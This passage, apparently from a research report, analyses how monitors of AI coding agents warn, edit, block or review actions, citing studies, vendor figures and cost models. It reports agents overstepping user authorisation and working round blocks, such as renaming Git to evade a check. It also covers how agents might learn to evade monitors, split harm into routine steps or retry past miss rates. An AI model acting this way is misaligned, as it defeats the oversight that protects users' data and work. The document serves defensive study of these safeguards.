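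In words, no deletion happens unless a backup has happened first. After every step, the monitor rewrites the formula to express what the rest of the run must satisfy. Listing the branches leaves $\varphi$ unchanged, a backup turns it into "true", and a deletion without a backup turns it into "false". While the formula is still $\varphi$, the monitor can work out that a proposed deletion needs a backup first.

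Alamdari and colleagues prove that the monitor's verdicts are correct if every step is labelled correctly, for example if a backup is labelled as a backup. When language models did the labelling, they were 98% to 99% accurate in a simulated science laboratory but only 77% to 79% accurate in a logistics puzzle. Alamdari and colleagues also tested the alternative of having a language model read the whole log and judge compliance directly. Smaller models began to fail on even a simple rule when the two relevant events were about ten steps apart. The strongest models handled the simple rule but deteriorated in a similar way on a complex one.

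Their system also tries to act before a violation occurs. It samples possible continuations of the run and estimates the chance of a violation within the next three steps. If the estimate is too high, it intervenes in one of these ways:

- **Resampling.** The agent's model writes five candidate outputs, and the system uses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- **Prompting.** The system adds the endangered part of the rule to the agent's prompt, with an instruction to comply. This changes the agent's input and leaves the choice of action to the agent, so it is closer to a warning.
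- **Switching.** Another copy of the model writes the action that runs. Its prompt contains the past actions and the rules, but not the task.

Each method had 40 runs per environment, on tasks such as delivering packages, cooking a meal and mixing paint. The rules required, for example, delivering one package before another or looking around after entering a room. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention lowered the violation rate without a significant loss in task performance. The paper plots the violation rates with 95% confidence intervals but gives no numerical values, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

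Finding at least one of the three interventions below the baseline is also a fairly weak result. If none of them had any effect, this would still happen by chance in about three combinations out of four. The study therefore doesn't establish that any particular kind of edit is reliable. Alamdari and colleagues also deliberately chose models weak enough to break the rules fairly often, and a stronger agent would leave less to correct.

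A more basic gap is that their formal definition of an intervention doesn't require the new action to serve the user's task. The monitor may replace the agent's input and output with anything that doesn't lower the predicted chance of compliance. Under switching, the model that writes the replacement doesn't even have the task in its prompt. Performance probably held up because this model took over only for occasional steps, after which the agent could carry on. In the branch example, such a model might just list the branches again, which would be safe but wouldn't help the user.

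Resampling avoids part of this problem because the agent's own model, which was given the task, writes the replacement. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a related system, Agent-C, which checks a tool call as the model writes it. If the call would break a rule given what has happened so far in the run, Agent-C goes back and samples one that complies. This falls between an edit and a block, because the system rejects the original action but the agent's model writes the replacement.

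### Rewriting what the agent reads

A monitor can also steer an agent by changing the results of its earlier actions. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor that does this, mainly to save tokens and correct errors. Simple rules trigger it after an error, after repetitive behaviour, or when a tool returns more than 3,000 characters. The supervisor can let the agent continue, add advice, send a question to a separate checking agent, or replace the tool's output entirely. When it replaces the output, it adds a note at the top telling the agent about the change.

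In a test on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use, overall accuracy was 50.9% with or without the supervisor. The supervisor cut average token use by 29.7%, even after counting its own tokens. Judging by the percentages, the supervised agents solved two fewer of the mid-level tasks and two more of the hardest ones. Without the rewriting of long outputs, token use fell by only 16%.

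However, rewriting made tasks take longer. The average task took 234 seconds without the supervisor and 321 seconds with it, and nearly all the extra time disappeared when the researchers turned off the rewriting of long outputs.

The rewriting also lost information that agents needed. Lin and colleagues found that details that looked useless, such as the structure of a web page or a sign that the text had been cut short, helped agents decide what to do. If the supervisor removes that sign, an agent can easily mistake part of a document for the whole. Lin and colleagues attribute small drops in accuracy on some other benchmarks to excessive compression, and warn that the supervisor may omit or invent details when a single output exceeds 200,000 characters.

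In one example from the study, the supervisor cut another agent's report from 47,902 characters to 1,438, and the system went on to answer the question correctly. The unsupervised system failed, but it had been searching a different company's website, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the cut. The study as a whole is evidence that agents can work from edited information, but it doesn't test whether such edits prevent harm.

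### How learning agents respond to edits

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, have studied edits for longer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes a "shield" between a learning agent and its environment, built from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. In one version, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In another, the shield checks the action the agent chose and replaces it only if that action would break the rule.

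When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer can penalise the agent for proposing it or credit the proposal with the reward the safe replacement earned. An agent trained the second way has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, because the shield always turns them into safe ones, so it stays safe only while the shield is in place.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyzes how different learning algorithms respond to such edits. It adds to the standard reinforcement learning model a probability $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ that action $a$ runs when an agent with policy $\pi$ is in situation $s$. An edit makes this probability differ from $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that the agent chooses $a$.

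A common algorithm called Q-learning ends up ignoring the edits. After action $a$ runs in situation $s$, earns reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, the algorithm moves its estimate of the action's value towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $\gamma$ discounts future rewards. The maximum assumes that the agent's best next action will actually run, so the prospect of a future edit never enters the estimate. The agent learns the policy that would be best if there were no monitor.

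Other algorithms do take the edits into account. One version of Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of the next action that actually ran. If an edit tends to reduce the reward in some situation, the agent learns to avoid that situation. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by the total reward each one collects, so they will favour a policy that evades the monitor, or exploits its edits, if doing so increases that total.

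These results concern training, and an agent such as Claude Code doesn't normally update its model during a task. They would matter more if a developer trained a language model on runs that a monitor had edited. Developers often train these models with policy-gradient methods, which make the text a model wrote more or less likely according to the reward that followed. If the reward comes from the edited run, training should favour proposals that lead to edits that raise the reward and discourage proposals that lead to edits that lower it. An agent might learn to propose careless deletions because the monitor always adds a backup, or to put the deletion inside a script where the monitor won't detect it. This is an inference from the earlier theory and needs testing on language-model agents.

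An agent reads the results of its actions, so it can also adapt within a single run. Agents sometimes do this when they are blocked, as the Anthropic model did when it gave Git another name to get around a check. It is unclear whether edits provoke this less often, but an agent that doesn't know about an edit has less reason to look for a way around it.

### Silent and disclosed edits

This is the main argument for editing silently, but silent editing has a serious drawback. Suppose the monitor replaces the shared deletion with a local one and doesn't tell the agent. The agent's prompt now contains its original command, followed by output from a different command. The agent may overlook the mismatch and tell the user that the shared branches are gone. Or it may list the shared branches again, find them all still there, and conclude that the deletion failed. It might then try to delete them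 another way, such as through the website that hosts the repository, where the monitor may have no control.

The monitor could avoid the mismatch by rewriting the record as well. In Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, the monitor's action replaces the agent's output, so the model later reads it as its own. The command and its result then agree, but any reasoning the agent wrote beforehand still supports the original action. Someone investigating the log would also think the agent chose the replacement.

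A disclosed edit adds a short note with the agent's proposed command, the command that ran and the reason for the change. The agent can then write an accurate report, or object if the monitor has misread the request. But a hijacked agent also learns which rule stopped it. The monitor could give such an agent a vaguer reason and still tell it that the original command didn't run. Lin and colleagues' supervisor discloses its changes, but they didn't compare it with a silent version, so the value of the note is unknown.

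The user needs to know about the edit too, and may have more at stake than the agent. If the monitor changes a command to delete local branches instead of shared ones, the user's own files are at risk. Showing the user the edited command before it runs would help, but this brings back the approval prompt and its problems.

Edits also make it harder to say who is responsible. When a monitor blocks an action and the agent tries something else, the agent wrote whatever eventually runs. But when an edit goes wrong, the fault may lie with the agent's original proposal, the developer who wrote the editing rule, or the company that switched the monitor on by default. Logging the proposed action separately from the one that ran at least shows what happened. The design in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* records each intervention and its outcome as a separate event.

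The same paper points out that an edit can let an unchecked action run. It proves that a gate keeps a run safe if the gate releases each new action only when the actions already run, followed by the new one, form a safe sequence. If the monitor checks one action and then substitutes another, nobody has checked the sequence that includes the substitute, so the substitute needs its own check. An inserted backup, for example, might copy private code to an archive that anyone can read.

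Good detection doesn't remove these dangers. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a critic model that predicted which runs would fail with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet interventions based on its predictions cut one model's performance by 26 percentage points and left another's almost unchanged. Although an intervention can rescue a run that was going to fail, it can also disrupt one that was going to succeed. An edit based on a false alarm could easily do the same, though the finding isn't specific to edits.

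There is little direct evidence on whether edits work better than blocks. Alamdari and colleagues compared their interventions with no intervention, and Lin and colleagues compared their supervisor with no supervisor. Neither study included a block. A better experiment would use one monitor and randomly assign the actions it flags to a silent edit, a disclosed edit or a block, then measure harm, completed work and the accuracy of the agent's final report.

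Until someone runs such an experiment, the safest edits are those whose effect on the user's task is easy to predict, such as removing a token from a message or saving a copy before a deletion. Changing which branches the agent deletes is much riskier, because the monitor has to guess what the user meant by "old branches". The agent can usually rewrite that command better than the monitor can, because it has the conversation with the user and can ask a question.

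## Blocking an action and letting the agent try again

Blocking an action avoids the main danger of editing it, because the monitor does not have to write a better command. But the agent may do worse on the rest of the task.

In the branch example, the monitor could end the task, leaving the user with a half-finished clean-up. It could refuse the deletion with a bare error such as "permission denied" and leave the agent to guess what was wrong. Or it could refuse and explain that the user never mentioned the shared repository, so the agent can revise its plan. All three stop the deletion, but they differ in how much useful work the agent does afterwards and whether it tries something equally harmful.

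### Refusing without an explanation

Operating systems often refuse actions with little explanation, so agents already encounter this kind of block. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 89 programming tasks, first with full control of the computer and then under restrictions like those a large company imposes. Under the strictest version, the agents could reach only listed internet addresses, could write to only a few folders and had no administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, which appeared as ordinary system errors.

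Under the strictest version, every model completed fewer tasks and cost more per task. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21%. Some agents retried, some looked for another route and some gave up. In most of the extra failures, the agent ran out of time or delivered a wrong solution. In a few, it stopped early.

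Part of the loss was unavoidable because seven of the tasks had no solution that complied with the restrictions. Those tasks could account for up to 7.9 points, more than Grok's whole loss. The restrictions were also more like a sandbox than a monitor's verdict on a single action, and no agents received explanations for comparison. Still, the rise in cost shows how much effort an agent can spend when it has to discover a rule by having its actions blocked.

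### Ending the task or explaining the refusal

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained a guard model, TS-Guard, to check each tool call before it runs. They compared two systems that used it, one that ended the task when it detected an attack and one that returned the guard's analysis to the agent, which could then choose a different action.

The tests gave agents harmless tasks with an attacker's instructions inserted. In AgentDojo, the instructions are in material the agent reads. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has one version with them in the user's request and another with them in a tool's output. Each cell below gives the percentages with no guard, with the task ended, and with feedback, in that order.

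| Agent and test | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.16 / 0.95 / 1.16 | 26.87 / 20.79 / 42.78 |
| GPT-4o, ASB request | 82.25 / 5.50 / 6.76 | 12.50 / 2.75 / 18.87 |
| GPT-4o, ASB tool output | 80.00 / 5.50 / 6.19 | 48.00 / 46.63 / 49.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 17.59 / 1.05 / 1.79 | 42.57 / 36.46 / 42.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB request | 95.25 / 5.75 / 7.25 | 18.75 / 4.00 / 30.00 |
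| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB tool output | 86.50 / 6.50 / 7.00 | 52.25 / 50.00 / 58.12 |

When the guard gave feedback instead of ending the task, slightly more attacks got through, by at most 1.5 points, but the agents completed more harmless tasks in every comparison. The gain was largest where ending the task had most reduced the number of harmless tasks completed. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed 42.78% of tasks with feedback and 20.79% when the guard ended them. It also completed more tasks with feedback than with no guard, probably because the attacker's instructions had been distracting it and the feedback brought it back to the user's task.

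The system that ended tasks also had a separate filter on what the agent read, which may account for some of the lost work. Both agent models date from 2024, and newer agents might recover better from a bare refusal or use the feedback differently.

Mou and colleagues then varied the feedback, using Qwen2.5-14B and the version of ASB that puts instructions in a tool's output. When the agent received the guard's full analysis, 7.00% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 58.12% of its tasks. With only a safety rating, 26.04% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 52.45% of its tasks. The rating alone was much better than no guard, but adding the explanation made the agent considerably safer.

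This differs from what Zhao and colleagues found for Qwen3.5-27B, whose safety score rose slightly when unrelated text replaced the explanation. The attacks may account for the difference. An agent that is following a planted instruction needs to know which part of its plan to abandon, and it can't learn that from a rating. If the agent has only chosen a risky way to do the user's task, it may find a safer one without much help.

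### Revising a partly unsafe plan

A monitor can also reserve the harshest block for requests that are harmful from the start. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model called Tri-Guard to choose between "proceed", "update" and "refuse". "Update" returns the plan to the agent with an explanation of what to remove and keep, and Tri-Guard then checks the revised plan. "Refuse" tells the agent to decline and ends the task.

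On the two versions of ASB, averaged over four agent models, Tri-Guard cut the share of successful attacks from 74.45% to 10.42% and raised the share of completed user tasks from 28.45% to 68.60%. When the same system used Tri-Guard's base model, without Sun and colleagues' extra training, only about 5.5% of attacks succeeded, but the agents completed just 26% of the tasks. Training made the guard ask for revisions more often, which let the agents complete many more tasks but roughly doubled the number of successful attacks. Whether a deployer should accept that tradeoff depends on what an attack could do.

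Agents did not usually get stuck revising their plans. Of 1,885 "update" decisions, 93.4% settled after one more round and 2.5% reached the limit of three attempts. However, a plan also counts as settled if the guard later refuses it, so these figures do not show how often a revision saved the task.

ToolSafe did less well in the same tests. When a tool's output contained planted instructions, Kimi-2.5 completed 57.72% of tasks without a guard and 10.05% with ToolSafe. Gemini-2.5-Pro's completion rate fell from 36.39% to 10.18%. Sun and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, and they changed some of the benchmark's settings. They also describe ToolSafe's feedback as a generic hint to try safer tools, whereas Mou and colleagues got their best results with the guard's full analysis. Even so, the results suggest that feedback written for one agent may make another stop working.

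A block can also prevent harm without getting the task done safely. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) gave an agent 45 ordinary computer tasks in which a tempting shortcut would damage something, for example by overwriting an unrelated file. Every task could also be completed safely. Without a guard, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the best guard tested, unsafe completions fell to 15, but safe completions stayed at 28. The sample is small and the guard failed to prevent most of the unsafe completions, but the result shows that retrying doesn't help unless the agent finds the safe route.

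### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's automated monitor, which Anthropic calls auto mode, normally refuses an action and lets the agent carry on. It works in this order:

1. Claude Code applies fixed rules. It allows actions that only read, such as searching a file, and most edits to files inside the project, because developers can review those edits in Git. It also follows the user's own rules, but sets aside very broad ones, such as a rule that allows every Python command.
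2. Nearly everything else, including the branch deletion, goes to a fast filter. This is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and answers with a single token. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
3. If the filter flags the action, the model reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Only the final instruction changes, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first reading.
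4. If the second check also rejects the action, the action does not run. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its call, along with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions. It resumes once the user approves one.

In the two checks, the model mainly decides whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic tells it to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not permit a mass deletion. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the user can clear many blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch the agent would overwrite. A general "you can force-push" is not enough. A specific approval normally covers one action, and a few kinds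 of action stay blocked whatever the user says.

When Anthropic let the monitor also read the agent's own messages and the output of its tools, the monitor caught fewer overeager actions. It missed the fewest overeager actions when Anthropic removed the user's messages and left only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that the user had plainly requested.

The original design gave the agent the monitor's reason for a block. In most sessions, the current version gives only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". That is more informative than the bare rating in Mou and colleagues' test but much less informative than the full analysis. In the branch example, the agent would learn from a rule name about irreversible deletion that it should be careful, but not that the shared repository was the problem.

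In an incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic says that auto mode blocked the second attempt and asked the user what to do next. Ending the task would have kept the report just as safe, but the user would have had to restart the work.

### What auto mode gets wrong

Anthropic tested an early version of the monitor on three sets of actions. The harmless actions came from 10,000 tool calls in its employees' real work. The overeager actions were 52 real ones that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. For the third set, Anthropic generated 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

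| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check reviews only the actions that the fast filter flagged, so it can release those actions but can't block any that the filter allowed. It therefore lowers false positives but can only raise false negatives. These rates imply that it released about 95% of the flagged harmless actions and about 11% of the flagged overeager ones.

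In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project), and the monitor treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. In other cases, the monitor treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of a new one. The fast filter can't reason at enough length to reach such a conclusion, which may be one reason it misses less. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewriting the instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

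The 17% is a rough estimate, based on about nine misses out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that somebody noticed, so it may leave out the kinds of overreach that are hardest to spot.

The monitor did somewhat better in more recent tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real programming work. Anthropic used some of the results to improve the monitor, mostly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. The miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic's announcement does not give a new false positive rate, so it is unclear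 whether the better detection came with more false alarms. The monitor missed a similar share, 11%, in the experiment with 1,053 testers.

Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. At the severity level that includes deleting rows from a live database, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to real use than an artificial attack is. But a model graded the harm, users chose their own mode, and the sample covered only flagged sessions, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and what they use it for.

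Outside tests can give much worse results. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on a stress test of 128 requests about running software systems, in which 81% of the harmful actions got through. Many were edits to project files, which the fixed rules in the first step allow without a check by the monitor. The researchers designed the requests to be ambiguous, so the 81% is not an estimate of the everyday miss rate, but it shows that these rules can matter as much as the model's judgement.

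### Why most blocks can be wrong and still worthwhile

Take again an agent whose 10,000 checked actions include ten harmful ones, which is an assumed figure. With Anthropic's rates for both checks, the monitor would correctly block about 8 of the 10. It would also block 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. The chance that a blocked action is harmful is then

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{blocked}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.83}{0.001 \times 0.83 + 0.999 \times 0.004} \approx 0.17$$

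so about one block in six is right. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, about two blocks in three would be right. If only one were harmful, the figure would be about one in 50.

The second check reduces false alarms. Under the same assumption, the fast filter alone would block about 9 harmful actions and 850 harmless ones. Adding the second check would prevent about 810 of those false alarms but let through one more harmful action. That seems worthwhile for routine programming, but it might not be if the extra harmful action could delete a company's only backup.

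If every block ended the task, even 40 false alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a long task involves 500 checked actions, all harmless, and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.996^{500} \approx 0.87$$

so nearly nine in ten such tasks would stop before they were finished. If the agent can try again, the same task meets two false alarms on average, and each may cost only another call or two. Anthropic says that a false positive costs a single retry and that the agent usually finds another way.

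Retrying is not always that easy. The blocked action may be the only way to do the task, for example when the user does want the shared branches deleted. The agent then has to ask, and if the user is asleep, the task waits until morning. The agent may also settle for a worse solution without clearly saying so. A false alarm on the last step of a long task can therefore do more harm than several false alarms on earlier steps.

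The same arithmetic helps interpret companies' figures. Anthropic reports that one customer, the payroll company Gusto, saw at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, and calls this evidence that the monitor is useful. But with a false positive rate of 0.4%, sessions of about 26 checked actions would produce that figure even if none of the actions were harmful. We can't tell from a count of blocks how much harm a monitor prevented unless someone checks whether the blocks were correct.

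### Auto-review in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's Codex uses a similar reviewer for actions outside a sandbox. The agent works inside the sandbox, where most actions run without review, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer path, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

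Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests, so the reviewer removed nearly all the interruptions. But the safer path was available in only four of seven cases, so we shouldn't assume that every retry succeeds. Seven cases are few, although Trębacz and colleagues report more generally that the agent recovers from over half of its denials.

They also report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. Some of the 0.9% it denied may not have been false positives, because people approve many prompts without reading them. On artificial test cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of three kinds of attack that used planted instructions. The denial rate for attacks fell to 90.2% when they included destructive deletions and data tampering. The researchers say that most of these misses were not serious and that they often agreed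 with the reviewer.

In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access and no reviewer, and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review. Auto-review seems to have prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. However, Anthropic is a rival of OpenAI, the test covered only one way of connecting the agent to a browser, and OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer soon afterwards.

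Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, also calls its monitor Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and explains each block to the agent. The user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations. Unlike Anthropic's monitor, Cursor's can open files before it decides, so it can read a script instead of judging only the command that starts it.

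The companies' figures are shares of different things:

| System | Published figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.4% blocked | Harmless tool calls in a test sample |
| Codex Auto-review | About 1% denied | Requests to act outside the sandbox |
| Codex Auto-review | 0.07% denied | All the agent's actions |
| Cursor Auto-review | About 4% blocked | Actions left after allowlists and sandboxing |

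Cursor's monitor is not necessarily ten times as strict as Anthropic's, because Cursor's 4% includes correct blocks and its reviewer sees only the actions that other rules could not settle, which are probably the riskier ones. A company can also lower its published rate without changing any decisions by sending more routine actions to the reviewer. All these figures come from companies that sell the agents.

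The three monitors also read different material. OpenAI's reviewer sees the output of the agent's tools and some of the agent's messages, which Anthropic removes. The extra context helps if, for example, the output shows who owns a branch. But it gives an attacker a way to address the reviewer directly, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

### Judging a command by what it does

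A monitor that reads only the command can miss harm in a file that the command runs, as can a person who sees only `python3 setup.py` in an approval prompt. For example, `make clean` may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system called Caper that runs each command in a sandbox before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves a copy of the environment, then runs the command with the network off and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and where it tried to connect. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

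In one test, the user asked for a database migration, which changes how a database is organised, and the agent ran `make migrate`. The command also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed it because it was exactly what the user had requested. Caper detected that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes and blocked the command. The agent then read the migration code, made a backup and ran only the part it needed, which left the tables intact.

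Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly destroys a file, and paired each with a safe task that uses the same request and command. In Claude Code, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 6.9% with Caper. The agent safely completed 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode and 40.2% with Caper, while false blocks on the safe tasks fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. On another set of 682 tasks, where the danger was often easier to see in the text, the share that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

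These tasks favor Caper because its designers hid the harm where a text-based monitor cannot find it. It is unclear how often real projects contain such traps. The researchers also replaced Anthropic's monitor model with one from OpenAI, so the results test the design of auto mode more than the product. Still, the safe twins help to show whether a monitor reduces harm because it has better information or because it blocks more actions. When the model read the whole conversation without the report of effects, the harm rate was 17.6%, but it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, the harm rate was 7.8% and the model blocked 1.0% of the safe twins.

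The timing of the information also mattered. A rival system let each command run, showed the agent the changes and left it to undo any damage. In 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks the agent never undid anything, and 33 of those ended in harm. Overall, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm with the rival system, compared with 7.8% for Caper running outside Claude Code.

Caper can only undo what happens inside its sandbox. If a command deletes branches from a shared repository on another computer, restoring the local copy does not bring them back. With the network off, the deletion fails safely, but the only new evidence the monitor gets is that the command tried to connect, so it still has to judge such commands from their text and any other information it has.

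### Limits on repeated denials

A monitor that allows retries also gives a harmful plan more than one chance. Suppose the monitor misses a harmful action with probability $m$, and the agent tries $k$ different versions. If the misses were independent, the chance that at least one version gets through would be

$$1 - (1 - m)^k$$

With Anthropic's miss rate of 17%, an agent would have a 17% chance of getting a blockable action through in one attempt, 43% in three and 98% in 20, if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not, because a monitor that recognises one version of an action will often recognise the next. But a monitor can also give different verdicts on the same action. Gomes and McPeak looked for cases in which Cursor's monitor might allow the same action six times and block it four, and rewrote its policy to reduce them. Where such cases remain, an agent could succeed by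 repeating the same action.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI therefore limit the number of denials. Regulators escalate in a similar way, but the immediate purpose here is to stop a dangerous or pointless cycle of denials and retries. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three consecutive denials, or after ten denials in the last 50 reviews. Any result other than a denial resets the consecutive count.

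Each system needs its second limit because an agent can avoid three denials in a row by doing something harmless in between. Claude Code counts every denial toward its limit of 20, however far apart they are. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that does nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 5,000 checked actions. Codex ignores old denials, so scattered false alarms will almost never trigger its limit, but an agent that makes one harmful attempt in every ten reviewed actions would not trigger it either.

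False alarms tend to occur together, although three in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent. For example, a monitor that has not been told that a storage server belongs to the user's company may block every attempt to use it. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the monitor lacks information about the user's systems. A person can quickly supply that information, so it makes sense to hand over to them even when the agent has done nothing wrong.

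Codex also lets the user correct a mistaken denial by selecting the denied action and approving it for one retry, without giving the agent a general permission. OpenAI's reviewer still checks the retry, with the user's approval as context, and can deny it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

Unattended tasks are harder because nobody is there to take over. When Anthropic first described auto mode, an unattended run ended at the limit. Its current documentation says the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. This lets tasks continue after a series of false alarms, but the limit no longer restricts how many times an overeager or hijacked agent can try. For a task that could reach anything valuable, ending the run seems safer, and the person who started it can restart it later.

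### Harm that no single action reveals

None of these monitors guarantees safety, as their makers acknowledge. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could disguise a harmful request or do damage inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed.

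A monitor that judges one action at a time can also approve every step of a harmful sequence. An agent might delete the shared copy of a branch because the user still has a local copy. An hour later, it might delete the local copy, assuming the shared one still exists. Either deletion alone would be easy to reverse, but together they destroy the work. Auto mode's monitor receives the agent's earlier tool calls, so it could detect the connection, but only if it searches for it among hundreds of other commands.

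An attacker could do this deliberately by splitting a harmful change into commands that each look routine. Wu and colleagues list this among the attacks that Caper might not stop, and neither of their sets of tasks includes it. A rule that covers the whole run, such as "never delete the last copy of a branch", would let the monitor catch the two deletions if it kept an accurate record of the copies. But someone would have to think of the rule beforehand, and blocking single actions is attractive largely because it works without such a rule.

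## Choosing a response by expected cost

When a monitor holds the command to delete the shared branches, it can rarely tell whether the user wants them gone or a colleague still needs them. It can still choose sensibly if it can roughly estimate how likely the deletion is to do harm and how bad the harm would be. It then picks the response with the lowest expected cost.

### The cost of each response

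Let $p$ be the probability that the action is harmful and $H$ the size of the harm. $H$ can be in any unit, such as hours of lost work, as long as every cost is in the same unit.

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | $pH$ |
| Warn | $W + p(1-r)H$ |
| Edit | $p(1-q)H + (1-p)D$ |
| Block | $(1-p)B$ |

A warning always costs $W$, because someone has to read it. If the action is harmful, the recipient cancels the action with probability $r$, so on average a share $1-r$ of the harm remains. An edit removes the harm with probability $q$, but it does damage $D$ if the action was harmless. A block prevents the harm, but it costs $B$ if the action was harmless. In the branch example, $D$ might be the work of recovering local branches that the monitor deleted by mistake, and $B$ the delay until the user returns and approves the deletion.

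### A worked example

Suppose that $W = 1$, $D = 3$ and $B = 10$, that recipients drop 60% of harmful actions after a warning, and that edits remove the harm 90% of the time. These values are only illustrative. Setting the costs of neighbouring responses equal gives the probability at which each response becomes cheaper than the milder one before it:

$$p_{\text{warn}} = \frac{W}{rH} \qquad p_{\text{edit}} = \frac{D-W}{(q-r)H + D} \qquad p_{\text{block}} = \frac{B-D}{(1-q)H + B-D}$$

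| Cheapest response changes to | Severe harm, $H = 1000$ | Mild harm, $H = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | $p$ = 0.17% | $p$ = 8.3% |
| Edit | $p$ = 0.66% | $p$ = 22% |
| Block | $p$ = 6.5% | $p$ = 78% |

If an action has a 5% chance of being harmful and the harm would be severe, the expected cost is 50 for allowing it, 21 for warning, 7.85 for editing and 9.5 for blocking, so the monitor should edit. If the harm would instead be mild, the expected costs are 1, 1.4, 2.95 and 9.5, so the monitor should allow the action.

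Severity changes every threshold because $H$ appears in all three denominators. A monitor that used one cut-off for all actions, such as blocking above 50%, would let an agent take serious risks with the only copy of a branch. It would also block some minor actions that would have been better to edit.

Warnings and edits are worth using only if they work often enough to justify their cost. When $H = 1000$, a warning has to stop more than 30% of harmful actions. If it stops fewer, then as harm becomes more likely, editing reaches a lower expected cost than allowing before warning does, so the monitor should never warn. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so prompts like the ones they saw would fall below this threshold. A note to the agent may have a much lower cost than interrupting a person, and if that cost is 0.1 instead of 1, the note needs to work only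 3% of the time. An edit has to remove the harm more than 69% of the time, or the monitor should go straight from warning to blocking.

### Earlier versions of the rule

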